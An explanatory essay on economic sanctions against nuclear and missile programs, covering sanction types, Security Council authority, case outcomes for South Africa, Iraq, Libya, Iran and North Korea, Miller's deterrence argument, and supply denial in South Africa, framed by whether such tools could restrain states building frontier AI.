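# Economic sanctions against nuclear and missile programs, and whether they could restrain frontier AI

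## What sanctions on weapons programs are and how success is judged

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, travel or technology that a state, group of states or other body (the sender) places on another state (the target) to change, constrain or punish its conduct. Governments have used them in response to invasions, coups, terrorism and human rights abuses. Since the 1970s they have also used them against states suspected of building nuclear weapons or long-range missiles, including South Africa, Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea. South Africa, Iraq and Libya ended up without nuclear weapons programs. North Korea has dozens of warheads, and nobody outside Iran can currently say what remains of Iran's program.

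*Strengthening the Non-Proliferation Regime* (Paul, 1996) traces proposals to punish nuclear cheating to the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have handed atomic energy to an international authority and punished violators without the possibility of a veto. Governments never adopted it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, has no text on sanctions, so the pressure has come from supplier countries and the UN Security Council instead. An international agreement to limit frontier AI (the most capable AI systems of a given time) would also have to deal with any state that built the banned systems anyway, and the nuclear and missile cases are the closest thing to a track record for doing so.

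Scholars do not agree on what counts as a sanction. *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts* (Jentleson 2000) defines sanctions as the actual or threatened denial of economic relations, with the aim of influencing a target on noneconomic matters or limiting its military capabilities. Under this definition, a threat counts even if the sender never has to carry it out, and denying a target centrifuge parts counts even if its leaders never change their minds. The definition excludes ordinary trade disputes and rewards, though other scholars include rewards. Paul would allow naval blockades as part of a sanctions policy. The UN Charter classes them as uses of force, which is more useful because stopping ships carries risks that customs enforcement does not.

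### The main kinds

A general trade ban cuts off nearly all commerce with the target. The Security Council imposed one on Iraq in August 1990, after it occupied Kuwait. Arms and technology embargoes are narrower, covering weapons and "dual-use" goods, such as precision machine tools, that have both civilian and military uses. Against a weapons program, such an embargo is a form of supply denial, which withholds the materials, equipment or knowledge the program needs, whatever happens to the rest of the economy. Supplier states coordinate export controls for this purpose through informal groups, chiefly the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987. Paul sees elements of sanctions in these controls too, because in practice they usually single out a few suspect states.

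Asset freezes block listed people, companies and agencies from using their money and property abroad, and often come with a travel ban. Financial exclusion goes much further and can cut the target's banks off from dollar payments. A bank normally makes these payments through a correspondent account, which is an account at another bank that can pay in dollars. If the target's banks lose these accounts, its exporters may have no practical way to collect money from willing customers. Secondary sanctions penalize firms or banks in third countries that deal with the target. They can force a trading company to choose between the target's market and the sender's, even if the company has broken no law where it is based.

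*UN Sanctions* (2013), a guide from Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the UN Security Council, has a shorter list of targeted UN measures: diplomatic restrictions, travel bans, asset freezes, arms embargoes and bans on particular commodities. The list leaves out secondary sanctions because individual states, mainly the United States, impose them.

Sanctions described as "targeted" can still be broad. According to a United Nations (2023) fact sheet, every new UN sanctions regime since 2004 has been targeted, meaning it has a limited focus on certain people, entities or activities. The fact sheet counts the sanctions on North Korea as targeted, but they ban trade in coal, minerals, textiles, seafood, industrial machinery and vehicles, restrict crude oil and refined petroleum, and ban the purchase of North Korean statues. Because North Korea has little else to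 sell, these measures are close to a general trade ban.

### Who can impose sanctions, and what makes them binding

The Security Council has the widest legal reach. Its authority comes from Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. Under Article 39, the Council determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then order measures short of armed force under Article 41, including a complete or partial break in economic relations. If it considers those inadequate, Article 42 allows it to use force, including a blockade. A weapons program can meet the Article 39 test without armed conflict. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, an account of the Council's practice, lists the spread of weapons of mass destruction among the general threats that the Council has recognized.

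Security Council decisions are binding because every UN member has agreed, under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, to carry them out. But a sanctions resolution needs at least nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Any of these permanent members can therefore block sanctions on itself or a friendly state.

The protection can continue after the vote. A committee of all fifteen Council members normally oversees each sanctions regime. The North Korea committee decides by consensus, so a single objection can hold up a new listing. Many committees also have panels of outside experts who investigate violations. Kapoor (2024), in *SBSCs Primer*, counted 14 active committees in June 2024, ten of which had expert support. Neither the committees nor the panels can stop a shipment, and the Council has no customs officers or bank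 supervisors, so a resolution takes effect only as far as each government writes it into national law and enforces it.

Individual states and the European Union can impose sanctions without a UN Security Council vote. The United States acts under its own statutes, chiefly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president block transactions after declaring a national emergency. EU sanctions require the unanimous agreement of member governments, after which an EU regulation binds people and companies across the bloc. These laws create duties only for those within the jurisdiction of the government or bloc imposing them. A Malaysian trading firm is not legally bound by an American embargo, but secondary sanctions are meant to give it a commercial reason to comply.

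### What a nuclear weapons program needs

A usable nuclear weapon needs fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), a design that sets off the reaction, and a means of delivery. Fissile material is usually the hardest of these to obtain. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes obtaining it as necessary but technically challenging for both states and terrorist groups.

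Making a weapon from uranium requires enrichment, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 above the roughly 0.7 percent found in natural uranium. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, fast-rotating cylinders in which the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall. One pass achieves very little, so a plant links many centrifuges and repeats the step thousands of times, according to the K1 Project's *Nuclear Weapons 101*. Most power reactors need only a few percent uranium-235. Uranium at 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How do countries create nuclear weapons* puts weapons grade at about 90 percent but notes that any highly enriched uranium could in principle be used in a weapon.

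A state that can make reactor fuel, which is about 5 percent uranium-235, has already done well over half the work of reaching the 90 percent used in weapons. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5 percent, a plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms, leaving 140. To reach 90 percent, it has to remove only about 132 more. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, and the effort is not strictly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but most of the work still comes before 5 percent. This is why so many disputes about weapons programs are disputes about civilian enrichment.

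The other route is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. It forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and a reprocessing plant must then separate it chemically from the intensely radioactive spent fuel. The European e-learning text *Nuclear weapons* notes that the technology for both routes overlaps heavily with civil nuclear power.

Designing a nuclear weapon is a smaller obstacle than it once was. The simplest type fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, and much of the physics behind it has been public for decades. Plutonium needs an implosion design, in which precisely timed explosives squeeze the core from all sides, and this takes much more testing and skill. An aircraft can deliver either type. A ballistic missile is faster and harder to stop, but it needs engines, propellant, a guidance system, and a warhead small and tough enough to survive the flight.

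Some of these steps depend on imports more than others. Many countries have some uranium ore, but far fewer can make the special steels, carbon fiber, vacuum pumps and power-supply equipment that centrifuges require, or the gyroscopes and machine tools needed for accurate missiles. Purchases of whole facilities are the easiest to stop, since the seller is usually a government or a large company with something to lose. Paul gives the example of Iraq, whose talks with Italy over a heavy-water reactor and a reprocessing facility stopped after Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor in 1981, because the Italians feared another attack. Knowledge is harder to restrict, because an embargo can't remove what engineers have already learned about building centrifuges. The later an embargo starts, the less it can withhold.

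### Five outcomes

Claims that sanctions "worked" often slide between quite different results. There are at least five:

- A program never started. The government considered a weapon, or might have, and made no serious effort to build one.
- A program slowed. Work continued, but it took longer or cost more than it would have otherwise.
- A program capped. The state kept some capability but held it under a ceiling, for example on how much uranium it enriched and to what level.
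- A program halted. Work stopped while the plants, materials and staff stayed in place, so that it could start again.
- A program dismantled. The state destroyed or gave up the weapons and the means of making them, ideally in front of inspectors.

These are easy to mistake for one another while events are under way. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea stopped producing plutonium, and inspectors could confirm it. But *Getting the Balance Right* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) describes how North Korea continued its weapons program by secretly pursuing uranium enrichment at the same time.

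What counts as success depends on what the sender wanted. Jentleson argues for measuring success by degree rather than as a yes or no, but with a minimum threshold, since almost any policy achieves something. Even slowing a program can matter, because, as Paul argues, a new government may come to power in the meantime and drop the project. If that doesn't happen, the sanctions have only delayed the program.

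### Why success needs a counterfactual

Judging whether sanctions affected a weapons program requires knowing how the program ended and estimating what the target would have done without sanctions (the counterfactual). The best-known attempt to quantify the effect of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. According to Jentleson, they give each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender achieved its aim and one for how much sanctions contributed, then multiply them. A product of 9 or more counts as a success, so a case must score at least 3 on both scales. If a state dismantled everything (4) but sanctions played a minor part (2), the product is 8 and the case counts as a failure of sanctions.

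The scheme is sensible enough, but the second score is hard to assign because it depends on a view of what would have happened without sanctions. Jentleson also considers the evidence behind the scores thin and mostly secondhand. Scorers may credit sanctions with something that military force achieved, which is the political scientist Robert Pape's main criticism of the study. They may also blame sanctions when some other part of the policy failed, or when the sender applied them badly. The causes are hard to separate in Iraq's case. Paul attributes its compliance largely to the terms that the victors imposed after the 1991 Gulf War, yet he also notes that it took four years of intensive sanctions. A selection effect further distorts the results, because senders mostly impose sanctions on states that the threat of sanctions has already failed to deter.

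The comparison also has to include the sender's other options. Sanctions that achieve little may still be better than a war, though a negotiated deal may be better than sanctions that achieve something. The harm sanctions can do also counts, including hardship for civilians, quarrels with allies, and the risk that outside pressure rallies the public behind the program.

Economic damage is a poor measure of whether sanctions succeed. Hardship produces compliance only if it reaches the people who decide, they mind it more than they value the weapon, and they believe that complying would bring relief. Any of these conditions can fail even when trade falls sharply. Conversely, a missing component can hold up a program in a country whose economy is doing well. By the UN fact sheet's estimate, UN targeted sanctions constrained the target in 28 percent of cases but forced a change of behavior in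 10 percent.

### The five cases

The North Korean and Iranian cases are still open. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that North Korea possibly has 60 assembled warheads and material for at least 30 more. South Korea's defense minister put the number at 80 to 120, according to CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026). In Iran, Israeli and American bombing in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged every known enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, whose exact location is unknown to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since then, as Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency's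 last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing began. It cannot establish the stockpile's current size or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Bombing is not one of the five outcomes above, and its effects are not a direct result of sanctions.

The demands in the table matter as much as the outcomes, because some of the sanctions were aimed at other issues than weapons. Much of the pressure on South Africa was about apartheid, and the UN sanctions on Libya were about airliner bombings.

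| Target | Years under sanctions | Main senders | Demand | Where the program ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | US nuclear sanctions 1975–1982; UN arms embargo 1977–1994 | United States, UN | Inspection of all nuclear sites; separately, an end to apartheid | Dismantled around 1990, after it had built six bombs |
| Iraq | 1990–2003 | UN | Leave Kuwait; then give up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles with a range over 150 km | Dismantled in the 1990s, before any nuclear weapon |
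| Libya | UN 1992–2003; US from the 1980s to 2004 | UN, United States | Hand over bombing suspects and renounce terrorism; the US also wanted the weapons programs ended | Dismantled from December 2003, before any nuclear weapon |
| Iran | UN 2006–2016 and again from 2025; US throughout | United States, UN, EU | Suspend enrichment; later, accept limits on it | Capped under the 2015 deal, then expanded; bombed in 2025, present state unknown |
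| North Korea | UN since 2006; US since the 1950s | UN, United States | Abandon nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles | Still growing: about 60 warheads (SIPRI) or 80 to 120 (South Korea's defense minister) |

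## Deterring weapons programs before they start

South Africa, Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea all started weapons programs, so their histories cannot show how often the threat of sanctions keeps a government from starting one. When a government considers building a bomb but drops the idea because it expects to lose trade and aid, there are no sanctions to study and often no documents. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that sanctions have succeeded mostly in these cases. His argument builds on a long dispute about why sanctions seem to fail so often.

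### Why the published success rates differ

The 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, counts 40 successes in 115 cases since 1914, or 34 percent. The third edition, by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), covers 174 cases and again puts success at about a third. The rate varied widely with the sender's aim and its prior relations with the target. Sanctions with modest aims, such as the release of a political prisoner, succeeded about half the time, against 30 percent for all larger aims. Sanctions on countries that had been on cordial terms with the sender succeeded in 46 percent of cases, and sanctions on antagonists in only 19 percent. Most of the successes against antagonists also involved military force or the threat of it.

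In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes in the 1990 edition and kept five, about 4 percent of the 115 cases. Of the 35 he rejected, he concluded that 18 were settled by force, six were not economic sanctions, and three were indeterminate. In the other eight, he found no evidence that the target had made the concessions the sender wanted. Pape counts a measure as a sanction only if it reduces trade in order to hurt the target's economy as a whole and so change its political behavior, and as a success only if the target gives way without the use of force. On this definition, an embargo on centrifuge parts that delayed a bomb by ten years would not count as a success.

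Pape's rule suits his question of whether sanctions achieve much by themselves. It is too strict for judging whether they help, since a government that faces both sanctions and bombers may give in because of both. Neither count is much use for studying deterrence, because both consist almost entirely of sanctions that senders imposed. Threats that the sender never carried out made up only 4.4 percent of the Hufbauer data.

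Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev tried to fill this gap with a data set, published in 2009, that covers both threatened and imposed sanctions from 1971 to 2000. They record whether the target gave in fully, gave in partly or negotiated a settlement, and whether it did so before or after sanctions began, so a threat that worked can count as a success. The data set also includes many trade disputes, which Pape would exclude. But it still leaves out any government that expects sanctions and so never provokes a threat.

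### Miller's argument and evidence

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) focuses on what leaders expect. Until the mid-1970s, a government considering a bomb had little reason to expect American sanctions. Then India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and Congress began writing penalties into law. The Symington Amendment of 1976 bars most American economic and military aid to countries that trade in enrichment technology without international inspection of all their nuclear sites. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 does much the same for reprocessing technology and also covers nuclear tests. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), once reliable information shows that a country has triggered these laws, the president must make a formal determination and cannot simply decline to apply them.

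A credible threat of sanctions matters only to a state with something to lose, so Miller looks at how far each state depended on the United States for trade, aid and military protection. Heavily dependent states had good reason to hold back after the laws passed, while less dependent states could go ahead, and some did. From then on, the United States mostly sanctioned isolated governments that had already decided they could live with sanctions, and the sanctions usually failed.

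Miller tested the argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and on his own list of American nonproliferation sanctions. In his dissertation, *Hegemony and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), he reports that dependent states have been less likely to seek nuclear weapons since the late 1970s, and that deterrence accounts for most of the decline in new programs. Nearly a dozen countries started programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. Miller's 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb* reports that sanctions against programs already under way worked in three of 22 cases. Four scholars review the book, and Miller replies, in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*.

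The data in Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) imply only about 15 weapons program starts between 1954 and 2000, in roughly 6,200 country-years (one country observed for one year). With so few starts, a single debatable case can change a result. Miller tested whether nuclear power stations make weapons programs more likely, and in one of the simpler models the link was close to statistically significant until he removed Iran. The sanctions findings rest on a similarly small number of starts, so the direction of the effect is more believable than any precise estimate of its size.

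### When the threat is enough

A simple inequality shows what the threat has to achieve. A leader who weighs only expected gains and losses will start a program only if

$$p \times B - C > d \times e \times S \times T$$

On the left, p is the chance that the program succeeds, B is what the weapon is worth to the leader, and C is what the program costs. On the right, d is the chance that other states detect the program, e is the chance that they then impose sanctions and maintain them, S is the loss per year from the sanctions, and T is the number of years they last.

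Suppose the bomb is worth $40 billion to the leader, and the program costs $5 billion and has a 50 percent chance of success. The expected gain is 0.5 × 40 − 5, or $15 billion. Suppose the leader also sees an 80 percent chance of detection, a 50 percent chance that sanctions follow detection and last, and a loss of $4 billion a year for ten years if they do. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 4 × 10, or $16 billion, so the leader narrowly decides against the program. If the country did little business with the countries imposing sanctions and stood to lose only $1 billion a year, the expected loss would be $4 billion and the leader would go ahead.

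Nobody can really put a number on what a bomb is worth. S should count only the loss that the leader feels, since ruling elites can often shift the burden onto opponents or groups without political rights, as Pape points out. Multiplying the terms is useful because it accounts for why even a ruinous penalty will not deter leaders who are confident that they can hide a program or that the sender will back down.

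Civilian nuclear power tends to raise both d and S. It gives foreign intelligence agencies reactors and purchases to watch, and it usually makes a country dependent on imported fuel. Miller compared 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons program 15 percent of the time if the country had a power reactor running or under construction, and 52 percent of the time if it did not. The declassified record is incomplete, but the gap is large. Countries seeking weapons were also more than three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year if they had such a reactor.

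The right-hand side should include only the losses that the program itself would cause. Suppose the leader in the example thinks there is a 20 percent chance of suffering the same sanctions without any program, perhaps over human rights or terrorism. Then the leader would expect to lose $8 billion of the $16 billion even without the program. The program adds only $8 billion in expected losses, which is less than the expected gain of $15 billion, so the leader goes ahead. Miller made the same point without the arithmetic in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Miller argued that the threatened sanctions must be credible and costly enough, but that governments must also believe they can avoid sanctions by not pursuing nuclear weapons.

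### The selection effect in numbers

Imagine 100 states that would all start a weapons program if nothing stopped them. The threat of sanctions deters 80 of them. The other 20 start programs and come under sanctions, and two of them then stop. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions counts two successes in 20 cases, or 10 percent. But sanctions and the threat of them stopped 82 of the 100 states, so the true success rate is 82 percent.

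In the roundtable, Matthew Fuhrmann compares this to speeding. The number of tickets police write shows little about whether traffic laws work, because drivers who slowed down never got one.

The comparison also suggests that imposed sanctions might still succeed against governments that misjudged how likely or severe they would be, as some drivers misjudge the odds or size of a fine. Governments that started programs before the American laws passed may not have expected sanctions at all. Others may have expected only American sanctions and then faced sanctions from much of the world. Fuhrmann reads Miller's analysis as placing Taiwan and South Korea in the first group, and Iraq and (for a time) Iran in the second.

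### Taiwan, South Korea and the states that never started

Taiwan and South Korea both had weapons programs by the early 1970s, and soon afterwards both began building nuclear power plants. The plants were supposed to free them from imported oil, but as Miller describes, they made both countries dependent on the United States for reactor fuel. Taiwan imported more than 80 percent of its energy at the time. When its officials met in 1977 to discuss American pressure over the nuclear program, most argued for accepting the demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. The United States also threatened to cut off South Korea's reactor fuel, and Canada threatened to withhold power reactors unless South Korea gave up a planned reprocessing plant. By Miller's account, both countries abandoned their weapons programs in the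 late 1970s.

In addition to the pressure over fuel, the United States threatened to cut aid to Taiwan and South Korea and to stop protecting them, which must have weighed heavily on governments facing China and North Korea. Taiwan nevertheless resumed secret plutonium work in the 1980s. It stopped for good only in 1988, after one of its nuclear scientists defected to the United States and Washington forced it to shut down a research reactor.

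Both countries had already started programs, so their cases show that dependence gives the United States leverage, but they don't quite show that the threat of sanctions prevents a start. In the roundtable, Julia Macdonald raises the related problem that Miller mostly infers what governments believed from what they did. Taiwan, for example, may have taken the American threats seriously but continued because it expected the United States to abandon it regardless, or because it thought it could keep the work secret. Miller agreed that the book needed more evidence from inside these governments.

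Sweden comes closer to a program that never started. Its officials wanted civilian reactors that could also produce plutonium for weapons. But the reactors used heavy water from the United States, and military use would have gone against the spirit of the agreement under which Sweden obtained it. By 1963 the officials had concluded that switching to reactors running on American enriched uranium, which came with inspections, would be cheaper. Miller treats this dependence as one significant reason among several why Sweden never built a bomb. This happened more than a decade before the Symington Amendment, so it is evidence that dependence on the United States can restrain a weapons program, but not that the 1970s laws did.

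Japan fits the timing better. After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, Japanese nuclear industry officials opposed even considering a weapon because it might harm their plans for reprocessing spent fuel. But Japan also had American protection and a public strongly opposed to nuclear weapons, and Miller concedes that these causes are hard to separate.

### Rival explanations

American protection is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because Miller measures dependence partly by military aid and the presence of American troops. An ally that hosts American troops has more to lose from a break with Washington (a higher S), but it also has less need for its own bomb (a lower B). Either could explain why it holds back. Miller's best answer is that South Korea started a program in the 1970s even though it had long hosted American troops, whereas no country firmly aligned with the United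 States has started one since the late 1970s. But South Korea's program began around the time the United States withdrew some 20,000 troops in 1971, so weaker protection may explain the start just as well. Bell (2023) credits American success to the country's material power and to a domestic consensus that let officials use all their tools together. If that is right, trying to isolate the effect of sanctions may be partly artificial.

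The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, only six years before the Symington Amendment. Fuhrmann points out that a statistical comparison of the years before and after 1976 might therefore pick up the effect of the treaty as well as the laws. Miller replied that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programs between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty alone was not enough to prevent them. In his models, joining the treaty and depending on the United States each reduced the odds of a program. His reply is fair but limited. Many of the countries that worried Washington had not yet ratified the treaty during those six years, so the period provides little evidence of how well it worked once they had.

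Supplier controls also tightened in the mid-1970s, when the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Miller doubts that these controls explain the pattern. The Soviet Union and the major European exporters also belonged to the group, so its controls should have held back countries of every alignment, but the countries that no longer started weapons programs were American partners.

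Most states may never have wanted a bomb. Miller lists 28 countries that had nuclear power programs and had not pursued weapons by 2009. Some faced serious threats, but many may have had no weapons ambitions to deter. If 60 of the 80 imagined states that held back had no interest in a weapon, only 40 of the 100 were ever candidates to seek one. Sanctions and the threat of them stopped 22 of those 40, or 55 percent. The observed rate is 10 percent whether or not those 60 states wanted a weapon, so studies of imposed sanctions can't show which is true.

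If countries had kept starting nuclear weapons programs at the 1960 to 1980 pace for another twenty years, there would have been roughly ten more programs than there were. Alliances, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the end of the Cold War also contributed to that difference. But if sanctions prevented even three or four of the ten, that is a large achievement given how few nuclear states there are.

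### Exceptions for Pakistan and India

Pakistan launched its program in January 1972, and India tested its device in 1974. Both were committed before Congress acted, so their cases are better evidence of whether Washington would stick to its own policy than of whether sanctions deter, and it often did not stick to it. The United States sanctioned both countries in the late 1970s, then waived the sanctions when other aims seemed more pressing. President Carter allowed fuel shipments to India despite a 1978 law that made nuclear exports conditional on full inspection. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan as a base for supplying the Afghan resistance, and it sent Pakistan military aid while the weapons program continued. When both countries tested weapons in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions under the Glenn Amendment. It lifted most of the remaining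 sanctions in 2001, when it again wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

Jayita Sarkar argues in the roundtable that a policy with this many exceptions was never really universal, and that the sanctions laws calmed critics in Congress but otherwise "did little." Miller replies that American policy did change greatly. Before 1964 Washington rarely threatened proliferators and even considered helping France with its weapons, but later it put heavy pressure on its own allies. Both points can be true. Exceptions matter to a country that expects to be indispensable to Washington, as Pakistan did in the 1980s, though they may matter little to one that Washington can easily punish. In the worked example, halving e from 50 to 25 percent cuts the expected loss from $16 billion to $8 billion, and the leader goes ahead.

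Andrew Coe argues that rewards should work under the same conditions as sanctions, and that they failed with Pakistan because it expected to get them whether or not it stopped its nuclear program. Miller thinks a more valuable offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have succeeded.

Highsmith (2023), in *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?*, notes that since 1998 the United States has not had to sanction a partner government for pursuing nuclear weapons. Miller's theory predicts this, but the same would be true if those partners had no interest in nuclear weapons.

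### An eroding threat

Miller is less confident about the policy's future than about its past. In the 1970s it was difficult to convince governments that sanctions would come, but by 2019, he wrote in the CNAS commentary, the difficulty was convincing them that sanctions would end if they cooperated. He cites Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran, which each gave up or limited a program and later faced continued sanctions, an abandoned deal or an air campaign. He acknowledges that North Korea had been violating the spirit of its deal, but only after the United States had repeatedly delayed the promised benefits. He recommends involving Congress in nuclear agreements, making sanctions relief prompt and substantial, and putting nuclear weapons ahead of other disputes with the same government. The first two may be hard to combine, because giving Congress more say over a deal also gives it more chances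 to delay the relief.

All four of these countries were adversaries with few American ties to lose, and under Miller's own theory the threat was least likely to deter such countries. Breaking promises to them probably damages future bargains more than it weakens the restraint of American allies. But Macdonald warns that if the United States pulls back from its trade and defense commitments to allies, it will have less to withhold from them, and they will have more reason to want a bomb.

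## Denying materials and technology: South Africa and missile suppliers

Supply denial can still work after the threat of sanctions has failed, because it does not depend on changing anyone's mind. When a supplier withholds an item, engineers have to buy it elsewhere, smuggle it, make it themselves or choose a design that does not require it. South Africa did all of these while building six nuclear weapons, and its former officials later described the work in unusual detail.

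A missing item delays the whole program only if everything else has to wait for it. According to *South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (1994), a study by ISIS, a Washington research group on nuclear weapons, South African engineers finished a bomb mechanism in mid-1977, but the country did not have enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb until the second half of 1979. The mechanism therefore had about two years of slack, meaning it could have been finished that much later without delaying the first bomb. An embargo that held up its parts for 18 months would have had no effect on the date of the first bomb, but one that held up the enrichment plant for 18 months would have delayed the bomb by the full 18. The delay to the program is the delay to the withheld item minus its slack, or zero if the slack is larger.

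### Reactor fuel and enrichment at Valindaba

The United States helped create South Africa's nuclear industry. It trained the country's scientists and supplied SAFARI-1, a research reactor that started up in 1965 under international inspection. It also supplied about 100 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to fuel the reactor over the next ten years. Meanwhile the South Africans developed their own enrichment process, which spun uranium gas through small stationary tubes instead of rotating centrifuges. They began building a pilot plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, in 1971. That year the government approved secret research on nuclear explosives, officially for use in mining, and in 1974 it approved developing a device and a test site.

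The United States stopped supplying fuel for the reactor in 1975. Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, dates the cutoff to 1976 and complains that the Americans kept the advance payment until 1981. The first stages of the pilot enrichment plant were running by the time of the cutoff, and South Africa later used the plant to make replacement fuel. The embargo came too late to prevent enrichment, and it gave the country a respectable civilian reason to continue. It may also have slowed the bomb program a little, because making reactor fuel took up some of the plant's capacity. ISIS estimates that without this work the plant could have made about 60 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

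A larger dispute concerned Koeberg, a French-built nuclear power station near Cape Town. Under a 1974 contract, the United States was to enrich South African uranium for the station. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which made nuclear exports conditional on full inspection, also applied to existing contracts. The United States refused to release uranium it had already enriched, but still demanded payment for the work. When it let South Africa sell the uranium in 1984, the market was so weak that the South Africans put their loss at 57 million rand, or about $30 million.

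Koeberg first ran on uranium that brokers had found in Europe, some of it made for a canceled Swiss power station, and later on uranium from China. South Africa also built a second enrichment plant and a fuel factory. In *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, Pabian (1995) considers both a costly result of the American refusal. Pabian, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had followed the program for over 20 years. The new enrichment plant had at least 15 times the capacity of the pilot plant. It reached full production only in 1988 and closed in 1995 because foreign suppliers could enrich uranium more cheaply. The fuel embargo thus made South Africa's electricity more expensive and left the country with far more enrichment capacity than it would otherwise have built.

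### Parts and workarounds

In November 1977, UN Security Council Resolution 418 imposed a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa and barred states from helping it develop nuclear weapons. But a simple bomb needed few of the items that supplier governments controlled. South Africa chose the gun-type design, the simplest kind, and its engineers avoided controlled equipment where they could. Pabian describes how they used a machine built for two-dimensional shapes to cut a precise three-dimensional part, and made their own press for the tungsten components. They bought a vacuum furnace from Germany and legally bought a precision measuring machine from Italy. At the enrichment plant, staff who could not import seals for the compressor shafts eventually learned to make them.

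The workarounds slowed South Africa's bomb program. Staff at Armscor, the state arms company that took over bomb production in 1979, admitted that their simpler equipment was less efficient. When they got around export controls, they had trouble finding spare parts. They built one preliminary bomb in 1982, but did not finish one that met their own safety and reliability standards until August 1987. ISIS reports that secrecy contributed to the delay by forcing them to make many parts in-house. They kept the work secret partly because Western intelligence agencies watched sales of controlled equipment. The controls may therefore have delayed South Africa more by making it afraid to buy equipment than by leading suppliers to refuse sales.

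It is hard to say how much time sanctions added. The best-documented interruption was caused by an accidental chemical reaction, not sanctions. It shut down the pilot plant in August 1979, and the plant did not deliver highly enriched uranium again until July 1981.

Pabian suggests that export controls may also have kept South Africa from building an implosion bomb, which needs more advanced equipment. But a lack of interest explains this at least as well, since an Armscor official told ISIS that a decision on implosion weapons was still ten years away when the program ended.

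Pabian also judges, more convincingly, that strict controls like those in place by 1995 would have badly hampered South Africa if they had come before the pilot plant, but that it could probably have built the rest of a gun-type bomb anyway. Supplier governments agreed on their first list of nuclear equipment to control in 1974, when the plant was nearly complete, and did not agree on controls for dual-use goods until 1992.

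### Did isolation encourage the bomb?

Most sanctions on South Africa were aimed at apartheid. The Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which Congress passed over President Reagan's veto in 1986, banned new American investment and imports of South African coal, steel, uranium and farm products. It also banned nuclear cooperation until South Africa signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the rest of the act would have stayed in place as long as apartheid continued.

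South African officials understood this. Stumpf recalls that the government thought joining the treaty would be worthless without political reform at home. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a book chapter based on South African and IAEA documents, argues that pressure failed because the leaders in Pretoria, who believed the threats and expected them to hurt, did not believe that giving up the bomb would spare them. The inequality from the previous section counts only the losses caused by the program itself, which were small for South Africa. Neil Barnard, a political scientist who later ran the country's intelligence service, wrote in 1977 that nuclear weapons "will not necessarily isolate South Africa any further."

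South Africa did give way once, to a much narrower demand. In the summer of 1977, Soviet satellites photographed two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert, where South Africa planned a trial with a dummy core. The United States threatened serious consequences, and France threatened to withhold fuel for the Koeberg nuclear power plant. President Carter wrote on a memo that the aim was only to prevent a test, and that the South Africans could lie about their plans if it helped them save face. South Africa abandoned the site within weeks but kept developing the bomb in greater secrecy.

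Stumpf believes that isolation eventually pushed South Africa toward the bomb, and that the fuel cutoffs were probably the turning point. Whether he is right depends partly on when the program became military. He says that its official purpose was peaceful until about 1977 and that the prime minister approved a deterrent strategy in April 1978, after the first fuel cutoff, the Kalahari crisis and the UN arms embargo. But in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), de Klerk dated the decision to build a deterrent to 1974, before any of those events. Stumpf's account also warrants some caution because he ran an organization that the fuel embargo had hurt.
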